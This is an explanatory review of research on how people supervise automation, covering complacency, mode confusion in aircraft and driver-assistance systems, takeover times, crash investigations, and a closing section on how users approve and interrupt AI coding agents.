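Studies that show only that people check a more reliable system less are not evidence of complacency. The two flight studies with a single failure mostly fall into this group, although they do show how unlikely a person is to catch a rare failure. Drivers' growing inattention over the weeks is not evidence of complacency either, unless a separate estimate of the risk shows that they looked too little.

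People can also miss some of the automation's failures and still do better overall. In another experiment, four groups had alarm systems that were 68.75% to 93.75% reliable and whose errors were missed problems. All four groups monitored better than a group with no alarms, and the group with the most reliable alarms did best. For the group with the least reliable alarms, the improvement took more monitoring effort and came with relatively worse performance on another task.

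### More automation, harder failures

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compares results under different degrees of automation, which avoids having to decide how often people ought to look. A system might only filter information, or it might also interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation is higher when a system reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

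Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if a result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
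| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt after it failed. The trend in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Awareness declined in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

The decline after a breakdown was steepest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing or carrying out actions, where the correlation was −0.90. ACC is past that point because it decides when to brake and applies the brakes. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. But the −0.90 comes from only two of the experiments, which gave −0.82 and −1.00, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

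These results fit Bainbridge's argument about skill better than they fit complacency. The experimenters measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation had completely broken down, and that performance depends on taking over as well as on noticing the failure. This may also be why the number of extra tasks made no apparent difference to the overall pattern, even though it mattered so much for detecting failures in 1993. Most of the experiments used students, and some researchers doubt that trends from such simplified tasks can predict performance in complex workplaces.

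## Mode confusion: not knowing what the system is doing

Looking at a machine more often helps only if the person can tell what it is doing. A driver can watch the traffic closely and expect ACC to fail, yet still be wrong about whether it is on. This driver is not complacent, and telling them to pay more attention might not help.

### Modes, errors and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does and how it responds to a command. Caps lock, for example, makes a keyboard's letter keys produce capitals. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's actual mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats these errors as a joint breakdown that requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the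 same input in different modes.

Mode confusion is the false belief that can lead to a mode error. A driver who wrongly thinks ACC is on, but brakes for a queue anyway, is confused but has made no error. An automation surprise occurs when the automation behaves in a way its supervisor did not expect, as Barshi explains in an article on aviation. People often discover their confusion through a surprise, but someone who knows the mode can also be surprised by how it works. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, therefore distinguishes between misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding its behaviour and failing to predict the next change.

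### How a routine input changed an aircraft's mode

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user gave a command. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that aircraft automation had created a harder problem. The automation could change modes by itself, for instance on reaching a target altitude, so a pilot could make a mode error by doing nothing.

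One of their examples is the 1990 crash of an airliner approaching Bangalore:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot had entered earlier, and the automation began the phase in which it captures that altitude.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. During this phase, that input also switched the automation to a mode called open descent.
3. In open descent, the engines went to idle and the automation controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose. It also ignored any altitude limits programmed for the approach.
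4. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep the selected speed only by descending very fast.
5. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, they could not recover, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier target. If so, the pilot had no reason to expect a mode change and no particular reason to check for one then.

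Displays can make such mistakes more likely. In one aircraft, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who confused the two modes could descend about four times as fast as intended.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Another 15% could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time. Only four responded completely correctly, and one of them was simply following standard procedure.

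Later in the flight, the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway, and the symbols for that signal disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking directly at the display, so checking it more often would hardly have helped.

The scenario deliberately included rare and difficult events, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight. But they do show that professionals can have serious gaps in their understanding without knowing it. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

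### Four ways to be wrong about ACC

ACC has far fewer modes than an airliner, but drivers get far less training than pilots. The table shows four common situations. Displays differ between makes, so the last column shows only what is typical.

| Situation | What the driver believes | What the system does | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC is on standby | ACC is keeping the gap | Nothing, until the driver sets or resumes a speed | An ACC icon, often grey or white instead of green |
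| The vehicle ahead turns off | The car will stay at its present speed | Accelerates to the set speed | The icon for the vehicle ahead disappears, and the set speed stays the same |
| The driver brakes briefly | ACC will resume when the brake is released | Stays on standby | The stored set speed, often dimmed |
| Lane markings fade | The car is still steering | Keeps controlling speed and gap but stops steering | The steering icon changes, and the ACC icon does not |

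In the standby case, the driver has decided to engage ACC, but it has not engaged. This may not be obvious immediately, because the car slows gently when nobody presses the accelerator, and that can feel like ACC responding to traffic. Three owners in the study by Moeckli and colleagues complained that the status icon in their own cars was hard to see.

When the vehicle ahead turns off the road, the driver may know that ACC is on but not expect the car to speed up. In a 2003 simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues, some participants predicted that an active ACC system would not accelerate when it actually would. The dashboard typically signals the change by removing an icon, and the pilots in the simulator were slow to notice this kind of cue.

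Braking is more complicated because makers follow different rules. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the manuals of nine brands. When a driver brakes with both ACC and lane keeping on, the brand and model determine which of the two switches off. They also asked 838 people who would be in control after the driver of a partially automated car pressed the brake. Of these, 87.4% said the driver would control the speed, so about one in eight did not expect this. For steering, 76.9% said the driver, which is true of only some cars. Only about half the respondents had ever used ACC, so the survey mostly measures what people would expect of an unfamiliar car.

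Drivers can also disengage a system without meaning to. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust and mode confusion*, observed 21 drivers in a partially automated car on a public highway. Many had trouble with the controls and accidentally switched the automation off, and some then thought it was still on. Some noticed a mode change only from the car's speed, for example when the car failed to slow down.

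Lane centering that drops out while ACC stays on may be the most misleading case, because the car still brakes and accelerates for traffic. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 110 km/h, on a bend with a radius of one kilometre. If it stops steering and goes straight, it starts to leave the lane after about 1.3 seconds. A driver with a hand on the wheel will probably notice the change in time, but one relying on the dashboard probably won't.

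### Experienced owners in a simulator

The NHTSA-sponsored study by Moeckli and colleagues tested whether owners who had used ACC for longer would make more dangerous mistakes. The researchers expected they would, because of complacency. The 24 owners drove through rural, motorway and residential settings where sometimes the car ahead braked harder than ACC could, another car cut in, or a vehicle was stopped in the lane.

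They made 30 errors between them:

| Error | Least experienced (8 drivers) | Moderately experienced (9) | Most experienced (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not respond to the alert to brake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Responded too late to a stopped vehicle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Left ACC on in a bend or exit ramp after it lost the vehicle ahead | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Kept the longest gap setting in a tight bend | 1 | 3 | 0 |

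The first two errors brought drivers closest to a collision, and only the least experienced group made them. More experienced owners trusted ACC more, but they were no slower to respond. Most drivers took over before any alert sounded. Of the 17 alerts that sounded, nine came when the driver was already responding.

This is evidence, though not strong, against the idea that experience with ACC makes drivers steadily more complacent. The five most serious errors came from at most four people. One of them ignored both alerts and had said beforehand that ACC gave none.

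The errors in bends were common in every group. They caused little danger in the simulator because the car ahead was travelling at close to the set speed, so ACC could accelerate only slightly. The same errors could have been dangerous behind a slow lorry.

Knowing the limits of ACC did not always help. One of the two owners who knew that ACC would not detect a stopped vehicle tried to slow down for one using the ACC controls, then took over so late that they nearly hit it. This driver did not recognise the error when watching the video afterwards. Most of the owners who wrongly expected ACC to react to the stopped vehicle switched it off and slowed down themselves.

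### How often do drivers get the mode wrong?

For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on English roads for about 40 minutes each. They recorded five cases of mode confusion among four of the drivers. In all five, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

One of these drivers was testing whether Autopilot could leave the motorway. The driver asked "will it do it?" and kept both hands hovering beside the wheel, ready to take over. A slight touch on the wheel then switched Autopilot off. Although the driver was alert and doubted the system, they did not notice, and nobody was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

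Another driver watched the road with both hands off the wheel and missed a message on the dashboard for 15 seconds. When a warning tone sounded, the driver seemed confused, and the safety driver had to explain what to do. Drivers can't look at the traffic and the dashboard at the same time, so a driver who is very attentive to the road may know less about what the car is doing.

Cars that offer several levels of automation give drivers more modes to confuse. In 2018, Feldhütter and colleagues found more mode errors when people alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put 16 drivers in a car with both levels on a highway in Gothenburg. Volvo's system ran Level 2, while a hidden person in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car. Three drivers accidentally switched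 off Level 2 by pressing a pedal, six times in total. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

Three drivers also did not know which mode they were in after taking over from Level 3. Two had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it returned to fully manual driving.

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the same drives and counted 25 cases of mode confusion in eight of the 16 drivers. Ten occurred with an older display and 15 with a new one the researchers had designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

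These counts depend heavily on the definition. Novakazi and colleagues included people who kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they were free to let go. Some of them had misunderstood the system, but drivers may also hold the wheel out of caution. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) criticises the common practice of inferring what drivers believe from whether their behaviour suits the mode. The strictest definition counts three of the 16 drivers as confused about the mode after a takeover, while the broadest counts half as confused at some point. All these drivers were using an unfamiliar car that changed modes unusually often, so neither figure applies directly to owners on their daily commute.

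Some owners are even wrong about whether their car has the system. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans with recent cars for which both ACC and lane keeping were standard equipment. Of these owners, 17.1% said their car had no ACC and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. The researchers relied on a catalogue and didn't inspect the cars, so some of these owners may have been right. But a driver who thinks the car has only ordinary cruise control will be surprised when it brakes for traffic.

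### Names and marketing

Product names may be one cause of this confusion. In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon coined "autonowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for claims that misrepresent how much human supervision an automated product needs.

FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) summarises the best-known evidence, an IIHS survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The survey asked them about five Level 2 systems, telling them only the names. For a system called Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist.

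The name Autopilot therefore added at least 15 percentage points, a large effect for one word, but up to a third of people believed the same thing about systems with other names. The survey measured first impressions, while owners also have a manual, a dashboard and warnings to inform them.

In an experiment in the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), subtle differences in marketing and training materials strongly influenced what people expected of a system. The Foundation concludes that such materials need to be balanced as well as technically accurate. A brochure can accurately describe everything a car does and still mislead readers by leaving out what it doesn't do.

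Among people who use these systems, the name seems to matter less. The Autopian's *New IIHS Study Confirms What We Suspected About Tesla's Autopilot* reports on a later survey of owners, in which users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, rather than Tesla's Autopilot, were the most likely to think it safe to use a phone, watch videos or read while driving. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may affect what they think is safe more than any name does. It is also possible that people who want to do other things while driving choose a hands-free system.

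Streetsblog's *Study* (2021) describes a survey by J.D. Power and MIT in which 37% of drivers correctly understood what an autonomous car can and cannot do. Among Tesla owners, the figure was 32%. That five-point gap is smaller than one would expect if Tesla's marketing were the main cause of the confusion. However, the question was about autonomous cars in general, so the answers don't show whether owners understood their own cars.

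Novakazi and colleagues used videos and interviews from the Gothenburg drives to trace each error to its main cause. Expectations from the media explained 12 of the 37 cases in which drivers did something inappropriate, such as trying to switch on Level 3 in the city because they had read that it worked there. They explained none of the 25 cases of mode confusion. In 24 of those, the driver did not understand how the two levels differed. The sample is small, and the researchers had to choose a single cause for each error. Still, names and marketing seem to affect what people think a system can do much more than whether they know it is on.

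### What experience corrects

Most of these drivers were beginners, and some mistakes stopped with practice. Each driver in Gothenburg took over from Level 3 about eight times, and all three cases of confusion after a takeover came at the first one, with none in the 112 or so that followed. But some drivers kept switching off Level 2 by accident because they never worked out what they were doing wrong.

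Experience also teaches drivers little about limits they rarely meet, such as ACC's failure to detect stopped vehicles. In the study by Moeckli and colleagues, only two owners in the least experienced group knew about this limit, and none of the 16 more experienced owners did. In a 2008 survey by Jenness and colleagues, most owners had read at least some of the manual, but 43% thought ACC would work well or perfectly to help them avoid a stopped vehicle in their lane. More experienced owners were more likely to think so.

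If a driver makes two trips a day, a situation that comes up on every tenth trip will occur 73 times a year. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 trips, the driver has a 48% chance of not meeting it that year.

People can also avoid learning by sticking to what they know. Sarter and Woods found that pilots became skilled with a few of the available modes and used those for nearly everything. This is a sensible way to handle a complicated machine, but pilots can fly thousands of hours without filling the gaps in their knowledge. A driver who changes cars, or whose car gets a software update, may find that some of what they learned no longer applies.

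Even expertise in the subject does not fully protect a driver from mode confusion. In *Autonomous driving systems*, Endsley (2017) recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S and reported mode confusion, despite being a leading researcher on how people keep track of what automated systems are doing.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) suggest that training should focus on the general fallibility of these systems and on the driver's own role, since drivers can't remember every limitation. A driver who brakes for every obstacle doesn't need to know which ones ACC can detect. But a driver can be sceptical of the system in general and still not know whether it is on, as the Tesla driver with the hovering hands found.

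## Taking back control in time

A driver may know exactly what the car is doing and see the danger ahead, yet still act too late. Researchers usually study the decision to disengage by measuring takeover time, which runs from the event that calls for a takeover until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver who takes over has to notice that something has changed, understand that it calls for action, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. Suppose a driver is using ACC and lane centering behind a lorry, and the lorry swerves around a broken-down car. The driver has to see the broken-down car, realise that their own car isn't going to brake, check whether the next lane is free, grip the wheel and steer, and then stop the car from swaying. A driver who is reading a message is slow to see the obstacle, and one who expects the car to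 brake is slow to realise that they need to act, even when looking straight at it.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 2.14 seconds for Level 2 automation and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above. The table shows which factors affected takeover time when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

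| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Getting a request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Getting an audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Having a long time available instead of a short one | +1.35 s |

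The figures for closed eyes and for audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The last row shows that takeover time reflects more than ability, since people take longer when they have more time. The slowest average in the collection came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 2.14 seconds to react travels 65 metres in that time. Hard braking on a dry road, at 0.9 g, takes another 53 metres, so the car stops after about 118 metres. If using a handheld phone adds 1.33 seconds to the reaction time, the stopping distance rises to about 159 metres.

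Averages also hide the drivers who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers can be much slower than these figures, and that collisions are outliers. A driver who never reacts has no takeover time, so an experiment's average could look reassuring even if some of its drivers hit the obstacle without touching the controls.

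### When nothing prompts the driver

With ACC or Level 2 automation, drivers often have to take over unprompted, but most research covers the easier case in which the car requests a takeover. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from takeovers without a request. Their review also covers only experiments in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, so its figures don't describe a driver who is steering with ACC on.

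Drivers seem to act later when they have to judge for themselves. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, which left them less time before a collision. When driving manually, most responded to hazards before they had to.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

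The best-known evidence on unprompted takeovers comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In three test-track experiments, the researchers tested how 106 drivers respond when highly reliable automation meets something it cannot handle. The main result concerns 76 of these drivers, whose responses Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

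The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 on a rural-style test track near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Each run went as follows:

1. Before the drive, 16 people read instructions and 60 had classroom training. Both groups learned that the system had limits, with objects in the lane as one example, and that they had to supervise it and intervene when necessary.
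2. For 30 minutes, the car followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h without a mistake. Drivers got a reminder if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.
3. As the car came over a crest, the driver could see a stationary object in the lane about 206 metres ahead. It was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The vehicle in front then blocked the view.
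4. When the object was about 60 metres away, or three seconds, the vehicle in front swerved around it. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share under these conditions could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

Most of the 76 drivers in the experiment weren't required to keep their hands on the wheel, and some of the 21 who crashed never touched it, although people sometimes say all 21 had their hands on it. Pipkorn and colleagues report that crash rates were similar with and without the requirement, and that drivers responded no earlier with it.

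Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. They reacted later than the other drivers at every step the researchers timed, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. The inflatable car surprised drivers earlier than the bag did, but they didn't steer any earlier. This suggests that drivers were late mainly because they didn't understand that they had to act, rather than because they didn't see the object.

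Distraction still played some part. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. A false belief that the car will handle everything could explain both the inattention and the crashes, because it gives a driver less reason to watch the road and less reason to brake.

The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about where drivers looked. Only drivers with high trust crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards and may have said they expected the car to stop to explain the crash. The test was also severe. A car braking hard from 70 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, so a driver with 60 metres left had two seconds to start braking, slightly less than the Level 2 average in the meta-analysis. Drivers had more time if they steered instead or had spotted the object from the crest.

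Drivers on a test track with two staff members behind them may also assume that nobody will let them crash. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of what happens on public roads. However, half the drivers crashed in the similar simulator test by Liu and colleagues.

Not reacting is sometimes the right choice. In *Do you trust me*, drivers used automation on public roads for a couple of hours before the car made a sudden evasive manoeuvre by itself. Most of them didn't intervene, which did no harm because the car handled the hazard. But a driver who waits to see whether the car will react may have too little time to take over if it doesn't.

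### Mental load during a takeover

Unlike the results for switching ACC on, where load had no detectable effect, the results for takeovers conflict.

In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues tested 37 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers used hands-off Level 2 automation on a motorway, once with the spoken 2-back task and once without it. In some events, the car ahead braked and a tone told the driver to take over, with either three or five seconds left before a collision.

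The 2-back task had no substantial effect on how quickly drivers braked or put their hands on the wheel. On average, they began braking after 1.16 seconds when they had three seconds to respond and after 1.28 seconds when they had five. Given the margin of error, the task could still have delayed braking in the three-second event by roughly a tenth of a second, or about three metres at 70 mph.

Two features of the experiment limit what this result means for safety. The researchers left collisions out of the analysis, so it couldn't show whether load made drivers more likely to crash. The tone also sounded as the car ahead began to brake, so drivers had less need to notice the braking themselves. A driver under load who got no warning might have done worse.

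In 2020, Du and colleagues also found no effect of load on takeover time in a study of 102 drivers who had four or seven seconds to respond. Their version of the n-back task occupied the eyes and hands as well as the mind, which should have made an effect easier to find. Goodridge and colleagues criticise Du's separate analysis of blinking because it treated repeated takeovers by the same people as if they came from more than 500 different drivers.

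In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues did find a delay. Their 42 drivers used simulated Level 3 automation while counting backwards from 3,000, working out directions from a spoken route or doing memory tasks. Each driver took back control 21 times, at a motorway exit, an accident or a foggy stretch, always with ten seconds' notice.

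Drivers took longer to take back control when they rated their load as higher. Each extra point on a 21-point scale added 0.07 seconds more during arithmetic than during memory tasks, so a ten-point rise would add 0.7 seconds more. Drivers under higher load also drove more slowly and steered more gently after taking over.

However, the drivers rated their load after each takeover, so struggling with a slow takeover might have led them to report a higher load, rather than the load slowing the takeover. With ten seconds available, a driver under load could also have finished a calculation before taking over, with little risk.

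*The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, Wagner's 2023 dissertation, describes two online experiments at North Carolina State University. Participants held visual information in memory while they watched a simulated automated drive, then had to decide whether and when to take over. They faced an ambiguous hazard in the first experiment and a system failure in the second. In both, sudden changes in load affected these decisions, but the effect depended on the level of load and on how far into the experiment participants were. This suggests that measuring only average load could miss the effect of sudden changes, though it doesn't show that busy drivers generally decide badly.

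| Study | Task during automation | Prompt to take over | Effect of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Various | Usually | No significant effect of demanding mental tasks on time |
| Du and colleagues | n-back with visual and manual parts | Yes | None on time |
| Goodridge and colleagues | Spoken 2-back | Yes | No substantial effect on time |
| Wang and colleagues | Memory, arithmetic or directions | Yes | Longer times with higher rated load |
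| Wagner | Visual memory | Left to the driver | Sudden changes in load altered decisions |

The cognitive control hypothesis may explain part of the conflict. It holds that mental load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate thought, but not well-practised reactions. A car that suddenly grows larger in the windscreen triggers braking almost automatically, whereas changing lanes requires the driver to check mirrors, judge gaps and decide. In a 2020 study by Choi and colleagues, load didn't slow drivers' first response to an obstacle, but each step up in load added 0.3 seconds to the time between starting to steer and crossing into the next lane.

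Cognitive load may also impair the last step of a takeover, steering the car. *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance* reports that load during automated driving impaired steering afterwards, but Goodridge and colleagues found no consistent effect on how steadily drivers kept their lane. The first study presented its n-back task on a screen, so drivers looking away from the road could explain the difference.

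*Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) is another paper on the Leeds drives, and it tests whether pupil size reveals drivers' load. Pupils were 0.29 millimetres wider on average during the 2-back task, and only three of the 38 drivers showed the opposite change. Yet the size of the pupil's response to the takeover request did not predict how quickly a driver reacted. A camera might therefore detect that a driver is thinking hard, at least in steady light, but not predict whether they will take over late. This paper isn't independent support for the finding that load leaves reaction time unchanged, because it uses the same drivers and takeovers.

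A more decisive experiment would repeat the Gothenburg test with a spoken memory task and no warning. Cognitive load seems most likely to matter when drivers have to work out for themselves that the car isn't going to stop.

### A fatal crash in Mountain View

Real crashes show whether drivers fail in these ways outside the laboratory. The NTSB investigated a crash on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, involving a Tesla Model X on Highway 101. The driver was using Autopilot, which combined ACC and lane centering, and had set the speed to 75 mph.

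1. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph towards a place where an exit ramp splits off to the left.
2. About seven seconds before the crash, the car began to steer left, into the paved triangle between the ramp and the main road. A concrete barrier stood at the far end.
3. About four seconds before the crash, the car was no longer following the other vehicle. With the lane ahead apparently clear, ACC accelerated towards the set speed.
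4. The car sped up from 62 to 71 mph and struck the end of the barrier. It gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver didn't brake or steer either, and died of their injuries.

The steering wheel sensor detected no hands in the last six seconds before the crash, and a game was active on the driver's phone. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered into the triangle because of its limitations, and that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and over-reliance on Autopilot. It also faulted Tesla's monitoring of the driver. The impact was worse because an earlier crash had damaged the barrier's cushion and the highway authorities had not yet repaired it.

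Six seconds is nearly three times the average Level 2 takeover time, so a driver watching the road would probably have been able to take over. This driver seems to have failed at the first step, noticing, unlike those in Gothenburg who looked at the obstacle and waited. The driver had told family members that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so knowing about a fault evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will be watching when it happens again.

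In other crashes too, neither the car nor the driver responds to an obstacle. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes one from December 2022, in which a car with Level 2 automation hit an engineering vehicle in roadworks on a straight, well-lit urban expressway at night. The car gave no warning. The paper attributes the crash to over-reliance, but without evidence of what the driver was doing and expecting, a crash report isn't enough to distinguish over-reliance from fatigue or ordinary distraction.

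### Investigations of Ford and Tesla

NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles. In January 2025 it upgraded the case, which covers about 129,000 Mustang Mach-Es, to an engineering analysis, after which it can seek a recall. The NTSB, which reported on the same two crashes in 2026, can recommend changes but not order them.

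NHTSA's main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot ran from 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. Among the crashes it examined closely, there were 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for ten seconds or more. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed did not brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard. NHTSA concluded there was a serious gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

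In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update with stronger attention warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash.

Later cases concern Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires supervision. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened a case covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. These failures differ from ACC not responding to a stopped car, but they also require the driver to step in unprompted.

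### Do cars with partial automation crash more?

Crash investigations leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. Suppose drivers using automation meet 100,000 stopped vehicles, brake in time for 99,990 and hit ten. An investigator who reads the ten files will find ten drivers who failed to act. The files would be the same whether those drivers would have hit five vehicles or twenty without automation. Investigators can learn from the files how supervision fails, but not whether automation makes driving more dangerous.

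Drivers do sometimes take back control in time. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which Tesla users describe braking when their car headed for a building or accelerated towards a moving train. Another driver avoided an object in the road only because their fiancé pointed it out. That takeover would count as a success in statistics, but it is little evidence that the driver was monitoring the road well.

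Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes that happen while Level 2 automation is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. Carmakers don't have to report how many miles their customers drive with it on, so the reports don't give a crash rate. Companies with many connected cars also learn of more crashes, which makes comparisons between brands unreliable.

Tesla publishes crash rates for Autopilot, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In Tesla's figures, cars crashed 43% less often with Autopilot on than when people drove with only the car's active safety features. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the difference shrank to 10%. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off in difficult conditions, so the remaining 10% isn't necessarily a benefit of automation.

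Insurance records cover all the driving a car does, so they avoid the problem of comparing easy miles with hard ones. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and similar features already did. IIHS president David Harkey described it as a convenience, like power windows or heated seats.

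However, the records generally show which systems a car has, not whether they were on. If drivers use partial automation for a third of their miles and it cuts crashes by 15% then, the car's overall crash rate falls by only 5%, and by less if those miles are mostly on safe motorways. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect. The insurance data are therefore evidence against a large change in either direction, but not against a moderate one.

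ACC may also change crash risk through the speed people set. In a 2021 IIHS study of 40 drivers, people were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on motorways with ACC or lane centering on. From the speeds alone, IIHS estimated that a driver using ACC had about a 10% higher risk of a fatal crash. That estimate leaves out any benefit from the longer gaps ACC keeps. It also doesn't depend on slow takeovers, so a driver who supervises ACC perfectly can still be in more danger because of the speed they set.

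## How people supervise AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have better data than car insurers, because they can log each time a user lets an assistant work alone, approves one of its actions or stops it. These logs are direct evidence of when users engage and disengage the assistant, but weaker evidence of how closely they monitor it, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the user read the request.

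The most detailed logs come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and can run commands and change files on a user's computer. A user engages an agent by giving it a task and deciding what it may do without approval. Before any other action, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request for permission. The user monitors the agent by reading these prompts or watching it work, and disengages by rejecting an action, interrupting the agent or taking over the job.

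### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People hand over more to a coding agent as they get used to it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, almost double the figure from the previous autumn.

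These figures could mean that users grew complacent and stopped checking after hundreds of sessions in which almost every action was harmless, much as some Volvo drivers became more distracted over a month with Pilot Assist. The extra interruptions don't rule this out, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add context in only about three turns out of 100.

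Anthropic interprets the figures as a sensible change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned off the approval prompts can step in only by interrupting, so the interruption rate should rise as approvals fall. Checking later can work well for software, because a programmer can test the result before releasing it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The product was improving over the same months, so the staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

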